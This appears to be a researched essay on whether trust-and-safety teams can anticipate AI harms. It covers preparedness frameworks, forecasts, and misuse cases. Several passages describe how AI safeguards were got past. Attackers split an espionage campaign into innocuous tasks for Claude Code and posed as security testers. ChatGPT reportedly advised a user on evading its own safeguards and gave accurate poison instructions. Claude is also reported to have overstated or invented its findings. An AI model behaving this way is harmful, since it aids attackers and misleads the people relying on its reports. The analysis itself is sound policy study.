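For each risk, the team would first test what OpenAI called the "worst known case". It would use the best prompts it could find and versions of the model with extra training for that kind of misuse, all without safeguards. It would then repeat the tests with safeguards. OpenAI could release a model only if the remaining risk was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if the risk was high or lower. It promised to test again whenever the effective computing power behind a model more than doubled.

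Forecasts mattered because some protections, such as security against theft of the model, take a long time to build. OpenAI gave a hypothetical example in which the team discovers a much better way of prompting and projects that cybersecurity risk will become "critical" within six months, when a new model finishes training. Based on that projection, OpenAI would have to stop training the model until safeguards kept the risk at "high" or below.

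OpenAI admitted that the thresholds were speculative. The company could also overrule its own experts. An advisory group would recommend what to do, but the chief executive or a deputy would decide, and the board could reverse the decision.

The team also had to look for risks nobody had listed. One method was a public competition for plausible but unusual ways to cause a catastrophe with AI. It attracted hundreds of entries in half a dozen languages. The winning ideas included interfering with patients' medicine doses and setting off a financial crisis, and OpenAI said the ideas would help it improve its tests.

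The team was also to use evidence of real misuse to update its risk ratings, revise its tests and notice new threats. Mądry (2023), in *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI*, told senators that iterative deployment had driven much of the company's understanding of safety. Although he was the main advocate of forecasting at OpenAI, he said in his talk that some unknown risks would come to light only when many people used the models.

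OpenAI described the opposite limitation in the 2025 version. It wrote that past deployments were an important source of information about existing risks, but that safeguards might be needed against new kinds of severe harm, "harms that have never been realized".

### Persuasion comes off the list

Of the risks OpenAI tracked, persuasion was closest to what social platforms already dealt with. OpenAI's sample scorecard for persuasion combined experiments with monitoring, but had blanks in place of real results. One experiment would compare how much money people gave to charity after reading text by a model or by a person. Another would measure whether long conversations with a digital "friend" changed people's political beliefs. Monitoring would show what share of users used the model for political persuasion and whether any election campaign relied on it.

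Outsiders worried about it too. Roughly 70% of the entrants to OpenAI's competition emphasised that its models could make malicious people more persuasive.

Under the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria. The harm must be plausible, severe, not achievable with the tools of about 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy, and the capability behind it must be measurable. OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" and that many of them need solutions from society as a whole.

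OpenAI did not say which criteria persuasion failed. Severity seems the most likely, since OpenAI defines it by mass casualties or enormous economic damage, and a change in voters' opinions is hard to express in those terms. Such a change may also happen too gradually to count as immediate.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company will now handle persuasion through rules for its models' behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. OpenAI also promised to keep studying how persuasive its models are. But the framework no longer sets a level of persuasiveness at which OpenAI must add safeguards or hold a model back.

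A practical argument for using trust and safety methods here is that influence operations usually need many messages and accounts, so investigators have a chance to notice and shut them down before they do much damage.

The disadvantage is that OpenAI loses advance warning. Investigators look for people who are already trying to manipulate others, and they may miss a careful propagandist. If they uncover a campaign months after an election, nobody can rerun the vote. OpenAI could have kept a threshold alongside investigations, since its 2023 framework combined a threshold with monitoring.

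### Does a separate team mean a poor fit?

People outside trust and safety ran the weapons tests on GPT-4, Anthropic's experts worked without the trust and safety tools, and OpenAI gave the assessment of catastrophic risks to a new team led by an academic. This does not necessarily mean that trust and safety could not do the work.

Specialisation explains the same facts. Virology tests need virologists, and a worst-case test may need someone who can retrain a model. A fraud investigator who does neither kind of work isn't showing a lack of foresight. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, welcomed the division into three tasks because what works best on today's models probably won't work on later ones. That is a reason to have separate teams even if everyone is equally concerned about the future.

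Workload may have mattered as much as expertise. ChatGPT came out during the GPT-4 testing and overloaded OpenAI's small trust and safety team. A team in that position would have struggled to take on a speculative new job, whatever its members thought about catastrophic risk.

Better evidence would be a record showing that trust and safety staff proposed such tests and managers turned them down, or that the staff were asked for such tests and refused. Neither company has published any such record.

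OpenAI's later reorganisations are another reason not to read much into the separation. OpenAI dissolved Superalignment in May 2024 and moved its remaining members into other research teams (Fortune, 2024). Heidecke's work as head of Safety Systems came to include preparedness evaluations, and OpenAI later advertised for a Head of Preparedness within Safety Systems. This put the two kinds of work back under one head, so the earlier separation does not prove that they didn't belong together. In 2026 OpenAI reportedly divided the Preparedness work among existing teams. TNW noted one argument for doing so, that people who build a model may act on a warning that a central team would only have filed. This argument does not depend on where the method came from.

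## When has trust and safety looked ahead?

In 2023, while biologists were testing Anthropic's model for dangerous knowledge, people in trust and safety were debating whether their field was too reactive. The Atlantic Council counted this among the field's main trade-offs. It observed that the work had focused on enforcement for many years, but that teams were increasingly studying how people might abuse planned products and helping to change the designs before launch.

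Suppose a dating app plans to show how far away each user is. A trust and safety reviewer may notice that anyone who checks the distance from three different places can work out where a user lives. The company can then show only a rough distance, or none. The reviewer can make this argument before anyone is stalked through the app, but has to know that some people stalk others.

The field calls this approach safety by design, an idea that Julie Inman Grant, Australia's eSafety Commissioner, popularised. Its principles are that service providers should be responsible for safety, users should have more control, and companies should be open about what they do. Some critics would rather start from users' human rights because they think this would prevent the same harms while better respecting other rights.

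### Forethought about things already forbidden

The Digital Trust & Safety Partnership, whose founders include Google, Meta, Microsoft and Reddit, made looking ahead the first of its five commitments. Member companies promise to identify, evaluate and adjust for risks while developing a product, with the aim of "adequate forethought". They might bring trust and safety staff into a project early, hire outsiders to assess its risks, or make one manager responsible for ensuring engineers act on the feedback. After launch, they are supposed to keep changing the product in response to what they observe.

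The commitment is narrower than it sounds because the partnership defines a risk as the possibility of harmful content or behaviour that the company's "relevant policies and terms of service" prohibit. A policy can cover acts that nobody has committed, but the definition leaves out harm in which no user breaks a rule. ARC's researchers were looking for that kind of danger when they tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to a new server.

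A published commitment also doesn't show what a company does. The Atlantic Council describes several obstacles to looking ahead. Growing companies often treat trust and safety as a "sideshow or speedbump" that can wait until they have users and revenue. There are few tools for predicting which harms growth will bring. Executives can hardly tell whether a trust and safety team is doing well, because there is no agreed way to measure harm that didn't happen. Many companies also made deep cuts to these teams in 2022 and 2023.

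These obstacles may explain some of what critics call a reactive culture. A team may spend its days on user reports because its members think only about past harm, or because the company gives them no time or authority to do anything else. Outsiders can't easily tell which is true, so forecasts by people who had time to make them are better evidence of how useful the field's knowledge is for anticipating harm.

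### A propaganda workshop before ChatGPT

In October 2021, 13 months before ChatGPT came out, 30 experts on disinformation and machine learning met for two days to discuss how language models would affect covert political propaganda. OpenAI had worried about this since GPT-2. It organised the workshop with the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied abuse of online services, and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank. Yoel Roth, then at Twitter, attended, as did Miles Brundage of OpenAI and Connor Leahy, who has since campaigned about the risk of human extinction from AI.

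*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) built on the workshop and on later research. By then, platforms and researchers had documented hundreds of influence operations and knew a good deal about how propagandists work. Specialists describe a campaign by its actors, their behaviour and the content they spread. Goldstein and colleagues considered how each of these would change if convincing text became very cheap to produce.

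Investigators often discover a propaganda campaign because many accounts post the same text. Propagandists copy and paste because writing a thousand different posts takes a long time. A language model lets them word every post differently with almost no effort, so Goldstein and colleagues predicted that campaigns would be harder to discover. They could predict this without any case of a propagandist using a language model, because they knew how investigators catch propagandists and what a language model does.

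*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* expressed high confidence that language models would be useful for influence operations, but not about how propagandists would use them. It listed open questions, including when easy-to-use text-generation tools would become publicly available. When the paper was published in January 2023, ChatGPT had been out for more than a month.

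Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues (2026) provide a rough check on the forecast in *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape*. They held workshops between March 2024 and January 2025 with experts on elections, extremism, scams, harassment and child safety. The table compares some of the predictions with what these experts described.

| Prediction in January 2023 | What experts described in 2024 and early 2025 |
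|---|---|
| More people and groups will run campaigns | A single person can do what once took a large operation |
| Campaigns will grow in scale | Harmful content is increasing in every field |
| Messages will improve when propagandists don't know the audience's language or culture | Attackers produce material in languages they don't speak |
| Conversations with chatbots will become a tactic | Extremists already use bots to recruit |
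| Propaganda will be harder to discover | Extremists build fragments of propaganda into generated landscapes, which followers recognise and moderation misses |

The forecast got the direction right, as far as these experts can tell. But several of their examples come from scams or extremism, and the last involves pictures, while Goldstein and colleagues wrote about text. The experts' accounts of what they had seen also don't measure how much propaganda there was or whether it changed anyone's mind.

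The effect on elections seems to have been smaller than many people feared. Kelley and colleagues cite analyses that found the harm subtler than anticipated. Their election experts expected AI to make only a modest difference, because the internet already held more false and misleading political content than anyone could deal with. Goldstein and colleagues had not predicted a changed election result, so the smaller effect doesn't refute them. But they mostly predicted what "may" happen, without giving a date or an amount, so even a few new propagandists would fulfill their prediction that more may appear.

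That vagueness limited what a company could do with the forecast. Goldstein and colleagues set out possible countermeasures for each thing a propagandist needs: a capable model, access to it, a way to spread the text and an audience that believes it. They deliberately endorsed none of these countermeasures. A developer could learn from their work that propaganda was a serious risk, but not at what point a model would be too useful to propagandists to release.

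### Less than 1% of the files

In June 2023, researchers from the Stanford Internet Observatory and the child protection charity Thorn made another forecast, about child sexual abuse material (CSAM) produced with AI, in *Generative ML and CSAM* (Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff, 2023).

Thorn analysed a sample of files shared in online communities dedicated to child sexual abuse. Fewer than 1% of the files were photorealistic AI-generated images, though the share had grown steadily since August 2022. About 66% of the AI-generated images in the sample were photorealistic.

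These images were rare enough that a team ranking its problems by prevalence would have put them near the bottom, but the researchers took them seriously because of how investigators find children in danger. NCMEC, the American clearinghouse, received more than 32 million reports in 2022, far more than the police could investigate. A picture nobody has seen before is one sign that a case is urgent, because the abuse may still be going on. An AI image is also new, but the child in it may not exist. If such images became common, a new picture would no longer be a reliable sign of urgency, and investigators might spend weeks searching for a child who isn't real.

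This argument depends on what a model can produce and on a weakness in how people respond, so it doesn't need a large count, much like the reviewer's argument about distances on the dating app. In the summary published by Stanford Internet Observatory, the researchers also forecast that images indistinguishable from photographs would be common "in the very near future". The observatory's announcement, *New report finds generative machine learning exacerbates online sexual exploitation*, warned that the misuse was growing and would probably get worse unless many groups intervened.

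### Did the flood come?

Thorn repeated its analysis the following year in *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* (2024) and found that the share of AI images that looked photorealistic had risen from 66% to 82.8%. Photorealistic AI images still made up only about 1% of all files in these communities. The images had become more realistic, as predicted, but the prediction about quantity had not come true, at least not yet. The number of images could still have grown if people were sharing more files overall, but Thorn did not publish the totals.

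Growth was clearer by 2025, especially in video. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, reported in *Harm without limits* (2026) that it had identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. It placed 65% of the 2025 videos in the most extreme legal category, compared with 43% of the other criminal videos it saw that year. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) gives the foundation's count of still images as 4,512 in all of 2025 and 6,310 in the first half of 2026.

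The foundation made its own predictions in 2023 and 2024, and considers them an "established and deeply concerning reality". It campaigns on this subject, and its counts depend partly on where its analysts look, but that is unlikely to explain a rise as large as the one from 13 videos to more than 3,000. AI material was still a relatively small proportion of what its analysts handled in 2025.

It is harder to establish whether AI images have overwhelmed investigators as predicted. NCMEC's *The work never stops* counts more than 1.5 million reports in 2025 with a link to generative AI, but 1.1 million of these came from Amazon's AI services and contained nothing that investigators could act on.

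Bloomberg later explained Amazon's reports from the first half of 2025. Amazon had scanned the data it used to train AI models and found matches with known pictures of real victims, according to Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS). It ticked the box marked "Generative AI" when it filed the reports. At least 78% of the reports with that box ticked in that period therefore involved no AI-generated images. The New York Times had meanwhile said in a headline that such images were "flooding the internet".

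AI companies did greatly increase the number of reports, but mostly in a way the 2023 paper isn't known to have predicted. Some evidence does support the original fear. One child safety expert told Kelley and colleagues that the workload was growing by as much as a couple of hundred percent a year while resources did not grow. Other parts of the problem remain poorly measured. Researchers interviewed 52 people for the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* and still could not tell how common it was for students to use "nudify" apps, which make fake nude pictures, on one another.

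### Early for the harm, late for the model

The 2023 forecast concerned abuse that had already begun. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) explains that people had earlier misused face-swapping tools, and that the image models developers openly released in 2021 and 2022 then made wider misuse possible, including by people without technical skill.

Offenders used Stable Diffusion 1.5 more than any other model. Runway ML released it in October 2022, and anyone could download a copy. Thiel and colleagues published their paper eight months later. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory found that the model's training data had contained child abuse images. The organisation that had assembled the data took it offline, but this did not affect copies of the model that people already had. In 2024, models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 were still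 the most popular in the dark web communities that Thorn studied.

The forecast came well before most of the harm, but after the most important decision, which was to release the model. If somebody had tested the model for this ability before October 2022, Runway ML could have changed it or kept it on its own servers. A capability assessment is meant to provide that kind of warning. In this case, the people who understood child abuse and the people who controlled the release worked in different organisations.

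Thorn then tried to influence developers earlier in the process. Thorn and the non-profit All Tech Is Human persuaded ten companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Stability AI, to commit to child safety principles. Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024) recommends measures for developing, deploying and maintaining a model. One of Thorn's stated aims is to reduce models' "capability to produce" abuse material, which goes further than training a model to refuse.

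Child protection groups have also asked for tests of models themselves. In Britain, AI-generated child abuse images are illegal, so a tester who got a model to produce one could be committing a crime. The government has moved to let designated organisations such as the Internet Watch Foundation test AI models. The foundation wants models tested before release and regularly afterwards.

This is the clearest example of people from trust and safety arriving at something like a capability assessment. They want to know what a model can produce before offenders have it, for reasons unrelated to human extinction or superhuman AI. However, they began this work in response to real cases, several years after the first ones.

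### What 43 experts expect

The forecasters of 2023 were researchers with an unusual amount of time to think about the future. Kelley and colleagues talked to a wider but still small group of 43 people from companies, universities and civil society in 15 countries, including moderators, lawyers and police officers. They held five six-hour workshops, all at Google offices, and four of the team's five researchers work at Google.

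Participants first described memorable experiences with generative AI. After a lesson on how it works, they wrote down changes they expected in their field over the next one or two years and discussed how attackers might use AI. They ended by writing an optimistic story, set two years ahead, about AI preventing harm.

All five groups thought AI would help both attackers and defenders, but attackers first. They disagreed about how much would change. The child safety group expected the most disruption because existing defences rely on recognising a limited collection of old pictures. In 2023, NCMEC received a million reports in one day for the first time, when a single meme went viral. It coped because software could group the copies together. Grouping would have been far harder if every picture had been different, as AI images would be.

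The scam experts expected the balance between scammers and their opponents to stay roughly the same. Both sides had been automating for years, and one participant described an arms race: "They get better, we get better." The harassment group thought AI would further strain a system that was already failing, but hoped AI would eventually be able to judge ambiguous posts in many languages. The people working on extremism pointed out that an attack also involves recruiting, raising money, training and planning, and that AI could help with each.

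Some of these forecasts go beyond what the experts had already seen, but most extend trends in their daily work. The study's design encouraged this, because the researchers asked about the next year or two and chose five kinds of abuse that the field already regarded as priorities. A danger outside these five could hardly have come up as a subject of its own.

Some participants were impatient with talk of the distant future. An expert on harassment objected to money going into what AI would be in ten years instead of into solving "the problems that we have today." An expert on extremism thought discussions of AI focused too much on speculation when present harm was so apparent.

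The expert on extremism who made that remark could clearly imagine harms that hadn't happened, even though the remark could be read as admitting to a reactive culture. The expert predicted that an AI model would soon make it easy to create 3D-printed weapons, and said that nobody was really prepared for it. Even the expert's optimistic story was about police using an audio deepfake to break up a group planning an attack with a biological weapon. The expert objected to giving such harms priority over those already happening.

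Another expert on extremism had tried to get past chatbots' safeguards and reported receiving answers on propaganda, bombs and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This was an informal version of the testing AI labs do, carried out by a specialist in terrorist content. It had no baseline and no check on whether the answers would have worked, so it is more a sign of curiosity about dangerous abilities than a measurement of them.

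### When the law demands foresight

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires some companies to look ahead. Under Article 34, online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the systemic risks of their services every year, including "actual or foreseeable" negative effects on elections, public health, children and fundamental rights. They must also do an assessment before they launch any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks.

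The law covers more than the Digital Trust & Safety Partnership's definition of risk does, because a harm can count even if no user has broken a rule. For example, in 2024 TikTok launched TikTok Lite in France and Spain, an app that gave people points for watching videos and inviting friends. They could exchange the points for vouchers. The European Commission opened proceedings because it suspected that TikTok had not properly assessed the risk of addiction, especially among children, before the launch. TikTok suspended the rewards and later made a binding commitment to withdraw them from the EU.

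The risk in TikTok Lite came from its rewards, not from users abusing the app. A moderator would have had nothing to remove, and an ordinary report form would have been little help to a parent worried about the rewards. The risk was still foreseeable, because people have long known that rewards can encourage compulsive behaviour.

The Act is a rough natural experiment because it required companies to look ahead, including some that had not chosen to. This case shows that a large company with an experienced trust and safety department could launch a product without the assessment the regulator thought necessary, even when the law required one. A single case can't show how well companies perform that duty in general. It isn't public whether the department raised the problem and was overruled.

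If platforms write good assessments under the Act, that would be evidence that their staff can look ahead when it is part of their job. It would be only weak evidence that they would have done so unprompted, because European law requires the assessments.

### A known abuse with a new tool?

Propaganda and child abuse images both existed long before AI. This suggests that trust and safety people can foresee an old abuse with a new tool, but not a danger with no precedent. The comparison below includes two of the tests on GPT-4 to check whether they involved dangers of the second kind.

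| Work | Had people done this harm before? | Had anyone been seen doing it with AI? | How did researchers investigate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence operations forecast | Yes, often | Little evidence of it | Workshop and review of research |
| Forecast on child abuse images | Yes, very often | Yes, in a small share of files | Sample of files that offenders shared |
| Weapons tests on GPT-4 | Yes, rarely | No known case | Experts compared the model with search engines |
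| ARC's test of self-copying | No | No | Researchers gave the model tasks and tools |

Like the forecasts, the weapons tests dealt with a known kind of harm. They examined whether a new tool would make it easier to make and use chemical and biological weapons, as people had done before. Threat models for such weapons draw on historical cases, much as Goldstein and colleagues drew on past propaganda campaigns. Of the four, only self-copying had no human precedent.

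The weapons tests differ from the other cases because the harm is rare and would be severe. Propagandists and child abusers are numerous, and many of them take up new technology quickly, so researchers can watch them do it. Thiel and colleagues could learn what image models could do from the images that offenders were already sharing. Researchers cannot do this for biological weapons, because no comparable community is sharing results, so they have to give a model the task to find out whether it helps.

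Trust and safety experience should be useful in designing that task. The reviewer of the dating app knew what a stalker wants and how the app could provide it. Someone who studies terrorists will know something about where their plans fail, and can look for the points where a chatbot would help. I don't think a person needs to fear the end of humanity to make that connection. But this work requires putting a harm with almost no cases ahead of harms with thousands, and several experts in the 2026 study thought that was the wrong order.

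Self-copying by a model is much further from the field's experience. There is no offender whose habits a moderator could know. Under the partnership's definition, it would count as a risk only if a company had first written a policy about its model's own conduct. The two forecasts, the expert workshops and the industry's commitments contain nothing like the theoretical reasoning behind ARC's test.

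The forecasts also came from organisations such as CSET, the Stanford Internet Observatory and Thorn, which do not run social platforms or have to work through queues of user reports. Roth and others with platform experience took part in the propaganda workshop, but a think tank, a university group and an AI company organised it. There is therefore good evidence that people who know online abuse can look ahead, but weaker evidence that the departments handling it every day can do so. Their staff may have the same knowledge but much less time to use it.

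## What has monitoring of real users shown about dangerous capabilities?

OpenAI and Anthropic employ threat intelligence investigators, who study particular malicious users and groups. Unlike most moderators, they can spend days on one case, and they see what people attempt with the newest models. If enforcement can reveal a dangerous ability, these investigators will probably be the ones to find it.

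### How OpenAI builds a case

OpenAI began publishing its investigators' cases in February 2024. By October 2025, it had described more than 40 networks that broke its rules, according to its report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). A network is typically a cluster of accounts that investigators have traced to one operation.

OpenAI's investigators write up each case under four headings: who the users were, how they behaved, what the model produced for them and what effect it had. In one case, a Russian-speaking malware developer used several ChatGPT accounts and returned to the same code across conversations, which suggested ongoing work more than idle testing. The investigators connected the accounts with criminal groups after finding evidence of the same activities in a Telegram channel. ChatGPT refused clearly malicious requests, so the developer asked for small pieces of code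 that could have legitimate uses and probably assembled them elsewhere. OpenAI closed the accounts and shared what it knew with other companies.

Evidence from outside the platform often helps identify the users. In one case, someone had registered a ChatGPT account with an email address reportedly also used to send phishing messages. Two security companies had already publicly described similar activity.

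Much of what the investigators see falls into what OpenAI calls a "gray zone". A request to translate a text or repair a program looks the same whether it is part of a crime or of ordinary work. The investigators therefore study patterns in a user's behaviour rather than judging one message at a time.

### Forty networks out of how many?

OpenAI's figure of 40 networks covers only the operations that the company found and chose to describe, so a rise could mean more crime or more investigators. The company also estimates that people use ChatGPT to recognise scams up to three times as often as others use it to commit them, but this ratio is little help in judging how much money the scammers took.

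The effects of misuse are hard to measure because they happen outside ChatGPT. In February 2026 OpenAI described a scam, probably run from Cambodia, that advertised a fake dating agency to young men in Indonesia. A chatbot flirted with the targets, then human scammers pressed them for larger and larger payments. The scammers seemed to be dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day. But OpenAI's main evidence was what the scammers had typed into ChatGPT, and it couldn't check whether they were exaggerating.

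Even when a model refuses to help with a plan, the user may carry it out by other means. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against the Japanese prime minister, and the model refused. The same user later asked it to edit progress reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. The wider effort apparently involved hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on the organisation's own computers, which OpenAI can't monitor.

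In October 2025 OpenAI also found no evidence that its models had given the hackers it caught offensive abilities beyond what they could have got from public sources. Like a capability assessment, this judgement includes a baseline, and it concerns real criminals instead of volunteers. But it covers only what these people asked for, with the skills they had and the models' refusals in place.

### Thirty targets and a false cover story

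Weeks before OpenAI published that judgement, Anthropic had detected hackers who got far more out of a model. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes their campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group attacked about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed that it broke into a handful of them.

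The hackers built a program around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that split each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to separate copies of Claude. Each task looked legitimate by itself. They also told Claude they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, but Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next stage.

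Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 because the suspicious activity had gone on for so long. Over the next ten days, it determined the campaign's extent, banned accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. This was a considerable success for monitoring, because Anthropic apparently caught a capable and well-funded group without waiting for a victim to complain, even though the group had disguised every step.

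Anthropic still caught the hackers only after they had broken in. They seem to have passed their access to other teams, and closing their Claude accounts could not remove anyone from a victim's network. Anthropic didn't say when the campaign began, so outsiders can't tell how long detection took.

Anthropic's tests had given some warning, since by March 2025 Claude could carry out a realistic attack on a simulated network if researchers supplied the software tools. Six months later, the hackers supplied such tools themselves, mostly free programs that security testers use. Anthropic had expected these abilities to grow, but wrote that it was struck by how quickly they had grown at scale. Tests on a simulated network couldn't have shown how soon a real group would organise many copies of the model against 30 targets.

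Claude was less useful to the hackers in this campaign because it often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting login details that didn't work. The hackers therefore had to check its results. A test that records only whether an attack succeeds would not measure that extra effort.

### Advertising for 80,000 websites

OpenAI took months to stop a much simpler operation. *AkiraBot*, by the security company SentinelOne's research group, SentinelLABS, describes a program that spammed the websites of small and medium-sized businesses. AkiraBot copied text from a website and sent it to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini with instructions to write a marketing message. It then posted the message through the site's contact form or chat window. The messages promoted a dubious service for improving a site's search ranking.

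The model worded each message differently, so filters that look for repeated text were less likely to stop them. Goldstein and colleagues had predicted this effect for propaganda in 2023.

The program's logs from January 2025 listed more than 80,000 websites that it had successfully spammed. The spammers had probably been active for at least six months, since the program's oldest known files dated from September 2024 and SentinelLABS found others dated right up to the time of its report, which includes a screenshot from March 2025. News reports, which also counted from September, gave the duration as four months. One of them, carried by the security news site OODA Loop, called the delay evidence that enforcement is "often reactive rather than proactive".

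After SentinelLABS shared its research, OpenAI disabled the access key that the program used. In its published reply, OpenAI didn't claim to have noticed the spam earlier. The spam would have been hard to notice, because 80,000 messages in four months is fewer than 700 a day and each request was for ordinary advertising copy. To OpenAI, the spammers may have looked like a small marketing agency. The website owners could see the spam far more easily.

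A capability assessment wouldn't have helped, because writing advertisements is not a dangerous ability. OpenAI had already listed spam among its worries in 2019. AkiraBot therefore shows that a company can forbid an offence, expect it and still fail to detect it. It is poor evidence that trust and safety teams can't anticipate new dangers.

### Hundreds of questions about poisons

OpenAI forecast that its models would pose a biological weapons risk, then rated some of them high-risk, and reports of real misuse followed. Fortune (2025) reported that in June 2025 OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said the company expected some successors of its o3 model to reach the "high" risk rating for biology. OpenAI feared that these models would help novices make a biological weapon. NTI's *Risky Business* describes how OpenAI gave this rating to ChatGPT Agent, which can browse websites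 and carry out tasks. OpenAI also rated GPT-5 high-risk that summer.

On 25 July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of users around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons. Its sources included current and former employees of AI companies, policy advisers and researchers who study biological weapons. According to a Gizmodo summary of the report, *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026), ChatGPT gave some of these users instructions that a high-school student could follow. Experts in biology and terrorism later reviewed the exchanges and judged some of the answers "deadly accurate". OpenAI banned the users but did not notify the authorities.

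The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* gives more of the Journal's account. Employees kept finding problematic answers after GPT-5's release. Executives reportedly told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often, because frequent refusals would obstruct health researchers. OpenAI then lowered GPT-5's risk rating that autumn. The law did not require the company to report any of the users.

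OpenAI told the Journal that most of the queries concerned poisons. It said it designs its models to refuse harmful requests, tests them before release, and can identify and disrupt attempts to obtain harmful biological information. It refers such queries to law enforcement when it considers the danger credible.

The rating depends heavily on whether a query concerned a poison or a biological weapon, because a poisoner might kill one person or a few, while OpenAI's framework is meant for harms that could kill or gravely injure thousands. Neither Pearl nor The Decoder says how many of the accurate answers were about biological weapons. If nearly all were about poisons, they were still a serious failure, but they are weaker evidence that GPT-5 could help cause a catastrophe.

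The number of users is a minimum, because it includes only those OpenAI detected or learned about in other ways. Hundreds of users among hundreds of millions is roughly one in a million, and a search for anything so rare produces many false alarms. Finding these users probably took a deliberate effort, which the June forecast had given OpenAI good reason to make. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) reports that such queries surged after OpenAI upgraded ChatGPT. If so, a count made before the upgrade would have been a poor guide to the number afterward.

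### A broken rule or a finding about the model?

If a company treats such an exchange only as a breach of its rules, it can ban the user and close the case. The ban is justified, but the model may still give the same answer to the next person. The table shows what else the company could learn from the exchange.

| Question about the exchange | How to investigate it | What might follow |
|---|---|---|
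| Did the user break a rule? | Compare the request with the usage policy | A warning or a ban |
| Is the user planning an attack? | Examine the rest of the account and any outside evidence | A referral to the police |
| Why did the safeguards fail? | Repeat the request in many different wordings | Further training or a better classifier |
| Would the answer help a novice? | Ask specialists, compare it with books and search engines, run a harmless trial | A new test or a different risk rating |

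The expert review suggests that OpenAI went beyond the first question, because banning someone who asked for a weapon doesn't require knowing whether the answer was accurate. But it isn't public whether the experts had finished their review when the rating was lowered, or whether their findings reached the people who lowered it.

The lower rating could be reasonable despite those findings, because an accurate answer gives little uplift if a library has the same information. Pearl argues that most of the known help chatbots have given violent people has been similarly limited. Members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, reportedly asked a chatbot how to modify motorcycles for jumping, and he thinks a good book would probably have helped them as much. OpenAI may have rated GPT-5 higher at first as a precaution, then found in better tests that it helped novices less than feared.

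A less favourable explanation is that OpenAI gave too much weight to complaints about refusals. Lowering the rating would have relaxed OpenAI's commitment to stronger safeguards while employees were still finding dangerous answers, which were evidence that the existing safeguards were failing. Neither Pearl nor The Decoder gives OpenAI's reasons, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

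Neither mentions an attack by any of the banned users. This is only mildly reassuring, because OpenAI hadn't told the authorities who they were.

### An account closed eight months before a shooting

OpenAI banned a user's ChatGPT account in June 2025. In February 2026 the user, then 18, killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia, before taking her own life, according to the police account in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

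O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained in a letter to the Canadian minister for AI why the company had banned the school shooter's account but not referred her to the police. An automated system had detected the account and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether she had broken the rules and whether to involve the police. OpenAI did not find "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a referral. Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026) reports that the company had considered alerting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. She later used a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public, although it has a system for recognising banned users who return.

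In a lawsuit against OpenAI, British Columbia's government gives a different account of the decision, alleging that the review team recommended telling the police and the company's leaders refused (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). No court has tested this allegation. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss dozens of similar claims by victims and families, arguing that they belong in British Columbia, where many of the witnesses and records are.

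The attacker's ChatGPT conversations may soon settle part of the dispute, because a California judge has ordered their release, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret* cites a Mother Jones report that ChatGPT had advised the attacker on getting around its own safeguards. If the conversations confirm this, the case will provide evidence about the model as well as about one user.

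Nobody has shown that the attack depended on expert knowledge from ChatGPT, so a capability assessment would probably have given no warning of it. OpenAI's monitoring did give a warning eight months before the shooting, when it flagged this account among those of hundreds of millions of users. The response to that warning failed, and so did the search for a second account.

OpenAI has since relaxed its criteria for telling the police, because a user may plan violence without discussing the target, the means and the timing with a chatbot. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the same account if it discovered it today, and that it had begun refining the criteria with outside experts "several months ago". If the new criteria were in force before the shooting, reviewing the accounts banned under the old ones might have led to a referral in time. O'Leary does not mention such a review. The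 question of whether OpenAI reviewed earlier cases under the new criteria also applies to the users who asked about biological weapons.

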